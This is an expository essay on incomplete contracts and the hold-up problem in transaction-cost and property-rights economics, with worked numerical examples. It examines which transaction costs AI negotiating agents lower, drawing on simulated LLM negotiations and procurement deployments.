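# Incomplete Contracts and Hold-Up When AI Agents Negotiate

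## Transaction costs, incomplete contracts and the hold-up problem

An incomplete contract leaves open what a party must do if some important future event, or contingency, occurs. Hold-up occurs when one party uses later bargaining to take the return on its partner's sunk investment, which is money already spent that cannot be recovered. Economists developed both ideas during the twentieth century, mainly to explain why firms exist and why two partners sometimes fail to make an investment that would benefit both. The ideas now also apply to AI agents, which are software built on a language model that searches, negotiates or transacts on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. Such agents can look for partners, haggle and draft contracts at very low cost, and some economists expect them to push the cost of using markets toward zero. Whether lower costs would also close the gaps in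 contracts and end hold-up depends on what causes these problems.

### Coase and the cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that textbooks of the time described an economy coordinated by prices, yet inside a firm a worker changes departments because a manager orders it, with no change in any price. He explained this by the cost of using the price mechanism. A buyer must discover the relevant prices and negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Coase thought specialists who sell price information could reduce the cost of discovery but not eliminate it. A firm reduces contracting costs by replacing many contracts with one, in which an employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within limits.

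Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for all the costs of using a market, including those of finding partners, bargaining, drafting contracts, monitoring, proving a breach and enforcing the terms. Coase's 1937 paper also contains an early account of why contracts are left incomplete on purpose. A buyer who wants a service for years cannot forecast which of several things the supplier should do in the later years, so the contract sets only the limits and the buyer decides the details over time. Coase argued that the longer the contract, the harder and less desirable it is to specify more than that.

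In a 1960 article, Coase considered the opposite case, a world without transaction costs. The parties to a dispute would then bargain to an efficient result whoever held the legal rights at the start, a conclusion now known as the Coase theorem. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) points out that Coase meant it as a reason to study positive transaction costs, but that some economists treat costless renegotiation as an accurate description of practice. The theorem is also the natural starting point for anyone who expects AI agents to make trade free of transaction costs.

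### Gaps, and what a court can verify

Without transaction costs, the parties could write a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). Real contracts are incomplete even when they look finished. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. Neither party means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract does not mention either case. Such gaps arise because people fail to imagine a contingency, decide that covering it is not worth the effort of drafting, or know that they could never prove it had occurred.

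That last cause rests on a distinction between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if both parties see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to whoever enforces the contract, usually a court. A client and a consultant may both know that the consultant did careless work, while a judge who hears conflicting accounts cannot tell. In *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, the legal scholar Scott notes that economists have designed contracts that would secure the right investment and the right response to later events, but these designs assume perfect, costless enforcement. Actual courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did.

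### Williamson's three conditions

Williamson recalls that the concept of positive transaction costs got a bad name because people could use it to explain any business practice after the fact. He identified the conditions under which these costs become serious, so that economists could predict which trades would cause problems.

Given an uncertain future, Williamson expects serious contracting trouble only where three conditions occur together: bounded rationality, opportunism and asset specificity. Bounded rationality means that people try to act rationally but have limited foresight and limited capacity to calculate. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* defines opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile", which includes breach, deceit and the exploitation of gaps in a contract. Asset specificity means that an investment creates value with one partner and much less with anyone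 else. Such an investment is called relationship-specific. Williamson argues that all three conditions are necessary by removing them one at a time.

If people had unlimited powers of thought, they would settle every contingency when they signed the contract. Even two opportunists with highly specific assets would then have nothing left to fight over, provided that courts enforced the contract. Williamson calls this a world of planning. If people had bounded rationality but were not opportunistic, contracts would have gaps, but these would be harmless because each side would promise at the outset to act for their joint profit and to ask only fair returns at renewal, and would keep the promise. If assets were not specific, even short-sighted and untrustworthy parties could do each other little harm, because competition would let either side take its business elsewhere and courts would deter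 outright fraud.

When all three are present, none of these protections holds. A buyer may have had a dozen bidders before signing, but once the chosen supplier has built equipment for that buyer alone, each depends on the other. If events then show that they should have agreed on a different action from the one in the contract, both could gain from the change, but they still have to divide the gain. Since neither has a good alternative, the bargaining can be long and devious, and may end in only a partial adaptation. Williamson counts the loss from the poor fit and the cost of the haggling as transaction costs, along with the cost of running whatever body settles disputes and of posting bonds to secure promises. All of these arise after signing, the stage his theory emphasizes.

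Every complex contract has gaps, but most business disturbances are small enough for the parties to settle in the ordinary course of dealing. In Williamson's view, gaps have serious consequences mainly when a disturbance is unusual and the stakes are high. The risk still raises the price from the start, because a supplier who must invest in specialized equipment without any safeguard needs a higher price to break even than one whose buyer has offered protection.

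### Quasi-rents

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) measure how much one partner can take from the other by the quasi-rent of an investment, which is its value in the present relationship minus its value in the next best use. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day to run it. Operating costs are $1,500 a day and fixed charges on the press are $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The press would bring in $1,000 a day elsewhere, so its quasi-rent is 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day.

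Only part of that $3,000 is at risk. A rival publisher would pay up to $3,500 for the press where it stands, so the original customer can force the price down to just above $3,500 and still have its printing done. This lets the customer take $2,000 a day. The owner's fixed costs are sunk, so the owner does better to accept than to move the press. Without a rival on the spot, the customer could have taken the entire $3,000.

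Hold-up does not require a monopoly in the usual sense. Many press owners may have competed for the business, since the power over price appears only after installation. Either side can hold that power. A newspaper without another press at hand loses heavily from a single missed edition, and the press owner can exploit this by alleging breakdowns or threatening to pull out. Even a clearly enforceable contract gives the newspaper imperfect protection, because the delay during litigation also gives the press owner leverage. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can send work to printers anywhere in the country, generally do not.

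Hold-up concerns economists more than a simple transfer of money would, because people who fear it change what they do. They keep standby facilities and larger inventories, and they choose less specific equipment to avoid being locked in. The loss comes from not building equipment that would have suited the work better.

### A unit worth adapting

A small example shows the size of that loss. Its numbers, in thousands of dollars, come from the basic game in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A supplier has a unit that is worth 10 to one buyer. The supplier can spend 8 to adapt it, which raises its value to that buyer to 22. Nobody else would pay anything for the unit, adapted or not. Both parties see whether the supplier has adapted it, but no court can verify this, so they cannot write an enforceable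 price that depends on adaptation. They agree on the price after the supplier has decided whether to adapt the unit.

Adapting is efficient because it adds 12 in value at a cost of 8, raising the total the two parties can share from 10 to 14.

The supplier's decision depends on the price it expects to negotiate afterwards. Once it has adapted the unit, the 8 it spent is gone whether or not a sale follows, so that spending does not affect the price. The adapted unit is worth 22 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. If the two split that value equally, the price is 11, which leaves the supplier with 3 after subtracting the 8. Without adaptation, they would split 10 and the supplier would get 5. The supplier therefore does not adapt, because adapting would raise the price by 6 but cost 8. The buyer is also worse off, since it gains 5 instead of 11.

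An equal split is only one possible outcome of bargaining. If the buyer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers next to nothing, as Yao and colleagues show by the same backward reasoning. The supplier accepts because refusing would be no better, and it recovers none of the 8 it spent. If the supplier names the price instead, it can charge the full 22, and the hold-up problem disappears.

| How the parties set the price | Supplier's net gain without adapting | Supplier's net gain after adapting | Does it adapt? |
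|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer names it | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 | No |
| Equal split | 5 | 11 − 8 = 3 | No |
| Supplier names it | 10 | 22 − 8 = 14 | Yes |

Let *s* be the investor's share of the value that its investment adds, *V* that added value and *c* the cost. The investor goes ahead only if *s* × *V* is at least *c*. Here *V* is 12 and *c* is 8, so the supplier needs a share of at least two thirds. The investment is efficient whenever *V* exceeds *c*, so hold-up prevents an efficient investment when *V* exceeds *c* but *s* × *V* is less than *c*.

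### Who owns the assets

The supplier in the example can foresee everything that will happen to it, whereas the owner of the printing press may have trusted the publisher naively. Such foresight is characteristic of the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the mid-1980s.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start by observing that if a contract has gaps, somebody must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. They call this the residual right of control, and they define ownership of an asset as holding that right. For example, a publisher might contract with a printer for a certain number of copies and then learn that a further run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

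Their model has two dates. At the first, the managers of two firms sign a contract and make investments that both can observe but neither can prove to a court. At the second, the relevant facts become clear and the managers renegotiate at no cost and with the same information, so the profitable extra run takes place whoever owns the press. Ownership still affects how they divide the profit, and because they foresee that division, it also affects how much each invests at the first date.

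Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the standard illustration. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, and the contract does not cover it. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the plant has no other source nearby. A plant owner who expects this may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. The owner could also avoid the problem by buying the mine in advance, which would give them the right to order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would need permission to try any new idea, and the owner could keep part of the gain in return for granting it, so the manager would have less reason to look for improvements. Control therefore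 leads its holder to invest more and the other side to invest less, so the best owner is the party whose investment matters most.

The mathematics is short. In the version that Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, sets out, each manager chooses an investment *x* that is worth *u*(*x*) inside the relationship and *v*(*x*) outside it, where *v* depends on the assets that the manager owns. In bargaining, each gets what it could have had outside plus half of the remaining surplus. The best choice for the two together would raise *x* until the last dollar spent adds a dollar inside, *u*′ = 1. The manager's own best choice satisfies

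½*u*′ + ½*v*′ = 1.

When a manager's investment raises joint value, half of each extra dollar goes to the partner. The investment also improves the manager's outside option (what a party gets if bargaining fails), and the manager receives half of that improvement through a better price. Because an extra dollar of investment is worth less outside the relationship than inside it, the manager's two halves always add up to less than the full return. Owning more assets raises *v*′, the outside return on an extra dollar of investment, which narrows the manager's shortfall but widens the partner's, because the partner then owns fewer assets.

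The same rule applies to the supplier. With an equal split, it gains 6 from adapting the unit, plus half of whatever adapting adds to the unit's value to other customers, which is zero in the example. If another customer would pay 4 for the adapted unit and nothing for the plain one, the supplier would gain 6 + 2 = 8 and exactly cover its cost.

Moore acknowledges weaknesses in the theory. Later theorists found that its predictions about ownership can change radically under a different bargaining rule. The theory also assumes that contracts are incomplete, without a fully convincing explanation of why the parties do not write better ones. That omission matters a good deal if a new technology is about to make contracts easier to write.

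### Waste after signing, distortion before

Williamson's theory and Grossman and Hart's property-rights theory place the damage from hold-up at different stages, and this difference bears directly on AI agents. Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, therefore calls it plain wrong to say that Grossman and Hart merely put Williamson into equations. In Williamson's theory, the damage comes from haggling after the contract is in force, when each side spends effort on moves that benefit it but produce no joint gain. This can happen even if a contract could have covered the original investment. Gibbons imagines that General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body had agreed perfectly on the site and design of a new plant. Once the plant is built, it has quasi-rents, and the two can still fight over them. In the property-rights theory, bargaining is quick and efficient, and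 all of the damage occurs earlier, when the parties scale down their investments or don't make them.

Klein and colleagues fall somewhere between the two. They discuss underinvestment but, as Hart observes, do not separate investments that a contract could cover from those it could not.

Evidence has not settled which kind of loss is larger. By 2006, Williamson could cite more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics, which reviewers found broadly supportive. But the classic tests check whether larger quasi-rents go with common ownership, and Gibbons notes that this prediction does not depend on where the quasi-rents come from. Moore, though a founder of the property-rights school, suspects that inefficiency after the fact matters more in practice.

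AI agents that reach terms in seconds could save much of the waste that Williamson describes, though people haggle because it benefits them individually, and they may haggle more once it takes little effort. Faster bargaining would not reduce the loss in the property-rights theory, which already assumes that bargaining is costless.

### What free bargaining leaves in place

The example of the adapted unit already assumes that bargaining is free and instant. If two AI agents replaced the supplier and the buyer and agreed on a price instantly and at no charge, the supplier would still recover 6 of the 8 it spent under an equal split.

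Bargaining earlier does not help either. The buyer could promise a higher price for an adapted unit, but once the supplier has paid for the adaptation, the buyer can deny that the work meets the description, and the court cannot tell who is right. If the buyer pays in advance, the supplier can keep the money and skip the work. A fixed price for the unit, adapted or not, gives the supplier no reason to adapt it. Some contracts are designed to get around the problem indirectly, such as option contracts, which let the buyer purchase at a fixed price without requiring it to.

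A clause requiring adaptation would remove the hold-up problem if the parties could write and enforce it at no cost. Suppose they agree on a price of 15 for an adapted unit and a court would award full damages for a plain one. The supplier then earns 15 − 8 = 7 and the buyer 22 − 15 = 7, where each would otherwise have had 5. Any price between 13 and 17 leaves both better off. Hart makes the same point about the power plant. If a contract can cover the plant's location, the mine can pay it up front to settle next door. His theory applies only when a contract cannot cover some part of the investment, such as the choice of a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently.

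The Coase theorem thus requires more than easy bargaining once the facts are known. According to Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016), the lesson of the 1986 paper is that ownership stops mattering only if the parties can also contract on the earlier investments, which is unlikely. For transaction costs to be zero, it must also cost nothing to prove what each party did.

The effect of AI agents depends on which transaction costs they reduce. An agent that only makes searching, bargaining and drafting cheaper does not change the supplier's decision. To change it, agents would have to make adaptation provable to whoever enforces the contract, get the supplier two thirds of the added value, or find another customer who would pay at least 4 for the adapted unit.

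## Which transaction costs AI agents lower

People have done most of the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do all of it at very low marginal cost. They suggest the larger effect may come from deals that nobody attempts today. An agent can collect many quotes at once, persist after repeated failures and open talks in January 2026 about a rental for the summer of 2027, because it is limited mainly by computing power, not a person's time.

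AI agents could also let markets use procedures that are too demanding for people to carry out themselves. Under deferred acceptance, a matching method from 1962, participants rank their possible partners, and the procedure matches them so that no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Few people could rank thousands of employers, but an agent with information about their tastes could do it for them.

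Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, takes the argument furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier imagines a family whose child has asthma. Their agent broadcasts a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent either pays it or picks another route. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a bargaining coalition just as quickly. Krier expects that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing, and that agents could ideally replace a legal battle over enforcement with an almost instant computation.

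Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents who shop and check prices on their own push the economy toward the Arrow-Debreu model, in which competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. However, their benchmark is a pure exchange version of the model, in which people trade goods they already own, so it doesn't address the hold-up question of whether someone will pay to create the good in the first place.

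In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question and warn that agents might merely redistribute gains. They recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, which largely failed to happen. Krier concedes that agents shift some costs to computing, that a single owner may hold out for an absurd price, and that courts must still enforce agreements. He also accepts that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy incentives to invest, and proposes letting people put a price on stability. In the hold-up example, though, a fixed price gave the supplier no reason to adapt the unit.

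### Seven costs and one supplier

The supplier in that example must spend 8 on an adaptation that adds 12 to the unit's value for one buyer. Whether lower transaction costs would change its decision depends on which costs fall.

| Cost | What an agent replaces | Evidence so far | Would lowering it make the supplier adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Hours spent finding and comparing partners | Theory, simulations, retail field experiments | Only if it finds a customer who would pay at least 4 for the adapted unit |
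| Eliciting preferences | Forms, filters and interviews | Mostly theory | No, both sides already know what the unit is worth |
| Bargaining | Human negotiators' time | Thousands of simulated negotiations, company deployments | Only if the supplier gets two thirds of the added value |
| Drafting | Routine legal drafting and mark-up | Company deployments, simulations | Not unless someone can prove what the supplier did |
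| Monitoring | Manual audits and reviews | Government audit systems | No, the buyer already sees the adaptation |
| Proving breach | Witnesses, experts and document review | Argument only | Yes, if a court then enforces the contract |
| Enforcing | Lawsuits and debt collection | Argument only | Only together with proof |

### Search and preferences

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a stream of consumers who incur a cost to check whether a product suits them and leave feedback for later consumers. Lower checking costs make consumers better off in the long run. More thorough checks can make them worse off if the platform records only whether a seller passed. A caterer who fails a check only because they are busy that day then looks the same as one who cannot handle a guest's diet, so later customers may give up on a good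 caterer. The paper also cites retail field experiments in which AI tools turned more visitors into buyers, which is consistent with lower search costs. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) describes software that helps more vendors find relevant public tenders by classifying them automatically.

A supplier's agent could search the whole market before the supplier invests its 8, but if the adaptation suits only one buyer, the agent cannot create a second customer.

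The buyer has an agent too, and lower search costs can work against the supplier. Suppose the buyer's agent finds a substitute that would leave the buyer with a gain of 12. The buyer would no longer pay anything for the plain unit, which is worth only 10 to it. For an adapted unit, worth 22, the two would split the gain over the substitute, so the price would be (22 − 12) ÷ 2 = 5. Adapting now raises the supplier's price by 5 instead of 6. Adaptation is still efficient, because it adds 10 over the substitute at a cost of 8.

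Agents could also make it easier to find out what people want, since they accept requests in ordinary language. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to work better for selling a house than for buying one, because a seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may weigh dozens of things, from the commute to the neighborhood's schools. Hadfield and Koh discuss what happens when agents' choices differ from what people want. If the mistakes are random and each consumer is small relative to the market, they affect only the consumers whose agents make them, but systematic mistakes could distort prices for everyone. They cite a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited pool of possible partners. When enough traits matter, small errors in the copies lead to worse matches than a person would get by meeting just two candidates.

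### Bargaining

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and the buyer knew more about demand. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of cases and captured 95.4 percent of the greatest possible joint gain, before counting the cost of delay. They needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the assumed delay costs, the extra rounds used up 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, and the loss would be far smaller if software finished each round in seconds.

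The least capable group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. A firm that uses a basic model to save money would therefore need to check separately that each deal is profitable.

The supplier cares most about how the agents divide the gain. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, sellers received on average 60 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 30 percent with Alibaba's. None of these averages reaches the two thirds that the supplier needs in the hold-up example, although the bargaining problem there is different.

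A principal can try to improve its share by changing the agent's instructions. Liang and Xu found that the patience written into the prompts explained 90 percent of the variation in the split that their design produced. A supplier in a hurry can thus deploy an agent that bargains patiently, and so can the buyer. Hadfield and Koh warn that competing to design the tougher agent could destroy part of the gain that both sides want.

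An agent's bargaining skill also matters. In the simulated supplier negotiations of *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the best model kept 0.811 of the bargaining range for its own side, compared with 0.50 for accepting the first quote. This benefits the buyer who deploys the model, but a supplier who expects to negotiate against the model has less reason to invest.

### When agents know each other's values

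The supplier and the buyer in the example each know exactly what the unit is worth to the other. Agents that share information easily could make this true of more trades, which might increase the gains from trade. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten language models in *Who Should Know What?* and found that the effect depends heavily on the model and the market.

In one trading game, two agents exchanged units of two goods using up to eight messages. Each agent knew only its own values, its own values and how the other side ranked the goods, or both sides' exact values. Each model was tested in 90 markets at each level of information. When agents knew the other side's exact values rather than just its rankings, total gains fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

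Exact values help an agent find a better trade, but they also show how much it can demand from the other side. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that increased the proposer's gain while reducing the total gain. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such counteroffers, exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points, and the first lost 22.5. With ten goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and exact values improved the results of nine models but left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

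The losses were largest in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Full information cut Claude Opus 5.5's realized gains from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4 to 62.1 percent. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many of those pairs did not trade.

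A third game, over the price of a single good, comes closest to the supplier's position. With two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. Under full information, GPT-5.1 as the seller took 97.3 percent of the gain when it made the offer and 0.4 percent when the buyer did. These shares are close to those in the theoretical cases where the supplier or the buyer names the price. When the agents knew only whether a profitable price existed, the seller's shares were 68.8 and 27.4 percent, respectively.

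Longer talks narrowed the difference without removing it. With six messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers received 74.5 percent if they opened and 32.6 percent if the buyer did. The side that opened also had the last chance to make an offer. If the supplier received those shares of the 12 that adaptation adds, it would get 8.9 when it opened, enough to cover its cost of 8, but only 3.9 when the buyer opened. Whether the supplier adapts would then depend on who opened, even though the talks cost the same either way.

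### Procurement

Companies already let software negotiate with suppliers, mainly on routine purchases. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes how much authority companies give this software. Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices uses a tool that marks up non-disclosure agreements on its own. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement.

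Many of the published figures come from Pactum, a company that supplies negotiation software to Walmart. Pactum said its software helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved the retailer 3 percent on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Pactum now reports that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software and typically cut costs by 1 to 7 percent. The industrial group Honeywell has used the software to conclude more than 2,500 negotiations, according to Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale*.

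A vendor has an interest in such numbers, and its customers can sound more cautious. Pactum lists the grocery company Ahold Delhaize USA under the heading "already autonomous", but in Pactum's *How Enterprise Procurement Leaders Are Putting AI to Work*, a director at the company says it has begun piloting AI-supported negotiations with select suppliers.

A lower price also doesn't necessarily mean a lower transaction cost. If Walmart pays 3 percent less and gives nothing in return, its suppliers receive 3 percent less, and the two sides together gain only the time they save. Savings in time and manual work are a better measure. According to Pactum, the environmental services company SUEZ cut the time to process purchase requests by 90 percent and eliminated 80 percent of manual reviews.

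These purchases are a poor test of hold-up. Revilla and Saenz report that most companies start with simple, repeatable purchases such as packaging, and the Walmart contracts in the Fox Business report covered equipment for the retailer's own use. Many suppliers sell such goods, so the asset specificity that Williamson considers a condition for hold-up is largely absent.

### Drafting, monitoring and proof

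Cheaper drafting would let the supplier and the buyer describe the adapted unit in great detail, but however precise the description, the buyer could still deny that the work meets it. Researchers have begun to test how well language models negotiate and perform written contracts, for instance in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026).

Some governments already use AI to monitor their purchasing. The OECD's *AI in Government* reports that Brazil's Alice system flags suspicious tenders and automates audits, which used to take 400 days on average, and that its findings have led to contracts worth billions being cancelled. Such systems help when nobody has had time to check, but the buyer in the example has already checked, so more monitoring would help only if it produced a record that a court accepts.

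Krier proposes automated escrow and reputation systems for contracts that are too small to justify a lawsuit. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work is done. If the buyer deposited 15 in advance, the supplier would no longer have to fear that the buyer would refuse to pay. But before releasing the money, the third party must decide whether the unit counts as adapted, and a court in the same position could not tell.

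Shahidi and colleagues also include contract enforcement among the costs that agents lower, but the market designs they then discuss concern matching, identity and privacy. Neither they nor Krier reports any measured fall in the cost of proving a breach. The evidence is therefore strongest for search and bargaining, where savings help the supplier only under special conditions. It is weakest for proving a breach, where lower costs would solve the supplier's problem directly.

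### Costs that rise

When offers take almost no effort to send, they can overwhelm the people who receive them. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where AI makes customized cover letters easy to write, so employers receive more of them and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Public buyers may face the same problem. Local Government Lawyer warns that AI could produce a surge of acceptable bids with no more staff to evaluate them, and that the bids may look nearly identical.

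According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing protocols let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and establish its identity, but none determines who gets the resource when many agents want it. Formal rules may help. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents reached stable matches more often through deferred acceptance, a formal matching procedure, than through free negotiation. Another remedy is to charge for access, which reduces congestion by restoring part of the transaction cost that agents removed. The internet company Cloudflare lets website owners bill agents that crawl their pages, and Shahidi and colleagues expect social media sites to consider charging for each post.

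Identity checks become more important for a similar reason. One person can run many agents under different names, so a platform that bans one account may soon face another from the same person. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identity cards and iris scans that confirm each account belongs to a different human. They expect agents to make verification cheaper, but the spread of agents also makes it necessary in many places.

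Sellers may also respond by making their prices harder to understand. In *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026), Patrick Collison, who heads the payments company Stripe, observes that firms profit from inattentive customers, for example by selling overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. He expects personal agents to erode these profits. Cowen adds that suppliers may use their own agents to collude on prices.

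*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated how sellers might react to AI assistants in 30 car rental markets. Half of the 200 renters in each market had an assistant, and the rental contract included an extra that customers paid for unless they cancelled it. While sellers kept their terms fixed, an assistant with authority to cancel saved its user $13.70 a day. Once sellers could adapt, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.70. In separate tests, renters with such an assistant cancelled in time in 97 percent of rentals, but in at most 13 percent if they had to cancel by phone. Few sellers in the simulated markets chose to obstruct cancellation, partly because they could earn a transparency badge that customers valued.

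Bargaining may become expensive again if better results require more computing power. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that the price of an agent could then rise in proportion to the stakes, at least until extra computing stops making much difference. When both sides pay for stronger agents to claim a larger share of the same gain, much of one side's spending offsets the other's. Suppose each agent costs 5 percent of the value at stake and the split remains equal. The supplier would pay 1.1 to bargain over an adapted unit worth 22 and 0.5 to bargain over a plain one worth 10. Its gain from adapting would fall from 6 to 5.4, further below the 8 it has to spend to adapt the unit.

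## Why cheaper drafting still leaves gaps

Drafting is mostly reading and writing, which language models do quickly and cheaply. A contract that covers more contingencies leaves the parties less to dispute later, so cheaper clauses should lead people to write more of them. How many more depends on how quickly the value of each additional clause declines and on what the drafter is paying for.

*AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) illustrates the basic trade-off with a man buying a used van. He can pay a lawyer now to add, say, a right to a new battery if the old one dies within 30 days, or pay a lawyer later if something goes wrong. He deals with the most likely and most serious problems first, so each further clause saves him less than the one before. Each also costs more to think of and write. He stops when the next clause would cost as much as it saves, which normally leaves some gaps.

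### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the right level of a service depends on demand, which is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The contract divides the scale into *n* equal categories and sets one level of service for each, suited to the middle of the category. A poor fit costs *V* times the square of the distance from the middle. On average this leaves a loss of *V*/(12*n*²). If each category costs *k* to draft, the parties want the *n* that minimizes

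*V*/(12*n*²) + *kn*.

Adding one more category reduces the loss by about *V*/(6*n*³), and the parties stop adding categories when this equals *k*, the cost of drafting one. The best *n* is therefore the cube root of *V*/(6*k*). With *V* = 6,000 and *k* = 1, it is 10. If AI reduces *k* to 0.001, it is 100, so making drafting a thousand times cheaper gives the contract only ten times as many categories.

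The loss from poor fit falls from 5 to 0.05, shrinking faster than the number of categories grows. So a contract can remain incomplete even when its gaps no longer matter much.

### Costs before and after performance

*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) starts from what it takes to prove a breach, rather than from the crude assumption of a fixed price per category. In its model, a purchaser hires a contractor who alone knows their own productivity. The purchaser offers a menu of effort levels with a payment for each, and also designs the evidence that could later show the contractor did less than promised. An arbitrator treats the contractor as innocent unless the evidence rules out the promised effort.

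This evidence has two kinds of cost. Front-end costs, which the purchaser incurs before the contractor acts, include foreseeing what may happen, deciding what each party should then do, and finding words that a court will understand. They arise for every pair of actions that the contract must tell apart, including actions that nobody takes. The purchaser incurs back-end costs afterwards, when establishing what the contractor did.

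If there are any front-end costs, however small, the best contract is coarse, meaning that it has a finite number of categories, and within each the contractor can do many different things without provably breaking the contract. The best contract is complete if there are only back-end costs, however large.

The demand scale, again with *V* = 6,000, shows why front-end costs have this effect. Suppose the drafter wants to split a category of width *t* down the middle. The split reduces the expected loss by *Vt*³/16. The drafter must now distinguish everything in the upper half from everything in the lower half, which costs κ × (*t*/2)², where κ is the cost of telling outcomes apart. If κ is 200, splitting a category of width 0.2 saves 3 and costs 2, so it is worth doing. Splitting one of width 0.1 saves 0.375 and costs 0.5, so it is not. Halving the width divides the saving by eight but the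 cost by only four, so below some width a split costs more than it saves. A lower κ reduces that width but does not eliminate it.

Back-end costs work differently because the purchaser pays only for proof of the effort that the contractor chose. Corrao and colleagues show that such a cost acts like an extra cost of production, lowering both the effort the purchaser asks for and the payments on the menu. But adding another effort level between two existing ones costs the purchaser nothing more, so the purchaser has no reason to stop adding them.

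Coarse contracts are easy to find. Corrao and colleagues cite Europcar's British rental terms, which set the charge for a dent in a small car's front bumper at nothing if it is under 2 cm, £542 between 2 and 5 cm, £694 between 5 and 15 cm, and £738 above that. A customer pays the same for a 6 cm dent as for a 14 cm one.

The model also helps explain why contracts worth billions of dollars still contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care". If the value of every unit of effort to the purchaser rises by the same amount, the deal is worth more, but matching contractors to effort levels more closely is worth no more than before, so the number of categories stays the same.

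### The case for more complete contracts

These results lead Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, to expect that AI could push contracts toward completeness. Front-end costs are what keep contracts coarse, and language models can draft, invent contingencies and write clauses for odd cases that no human lawyer would think to include, at almost no extra cost.

Rinehart explains the coarseness by saying that an eleventh level of performance must be distinguished from the levels around it, and that the number of distinctions grows with *n*². If total drafting cost were *kn*², AI would help even less than in the first calculation. The best *n* would be the fourth root of *V*/(12*k*), so a thousandfold fall in *k* would multiply the number of categories by only 5.6.

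In the model of Corrao and colleagues, however, the square applies to the width of the category being split. Drafting *n* equal categories costs κ/2 × (1 − 1/*n*), which never exceeds κ/2. With this cost, the best *n* in the illustration is *V*/(3κ), so halving κ doubles the best number of categories.

| What the drafter pays for | Best number of categories | Starting number | After a thousandfold fall in cost |
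|---|---|---|---|
| Each category, at a fixed price | Cube root of *V*/(6*k*) | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost growing with *n*² | Fourth root of *V*/(12*k*) | 10 | 56 |
| Telling pairs of outcomes apart | *V*/(3κ) | 10 | 10,000 |

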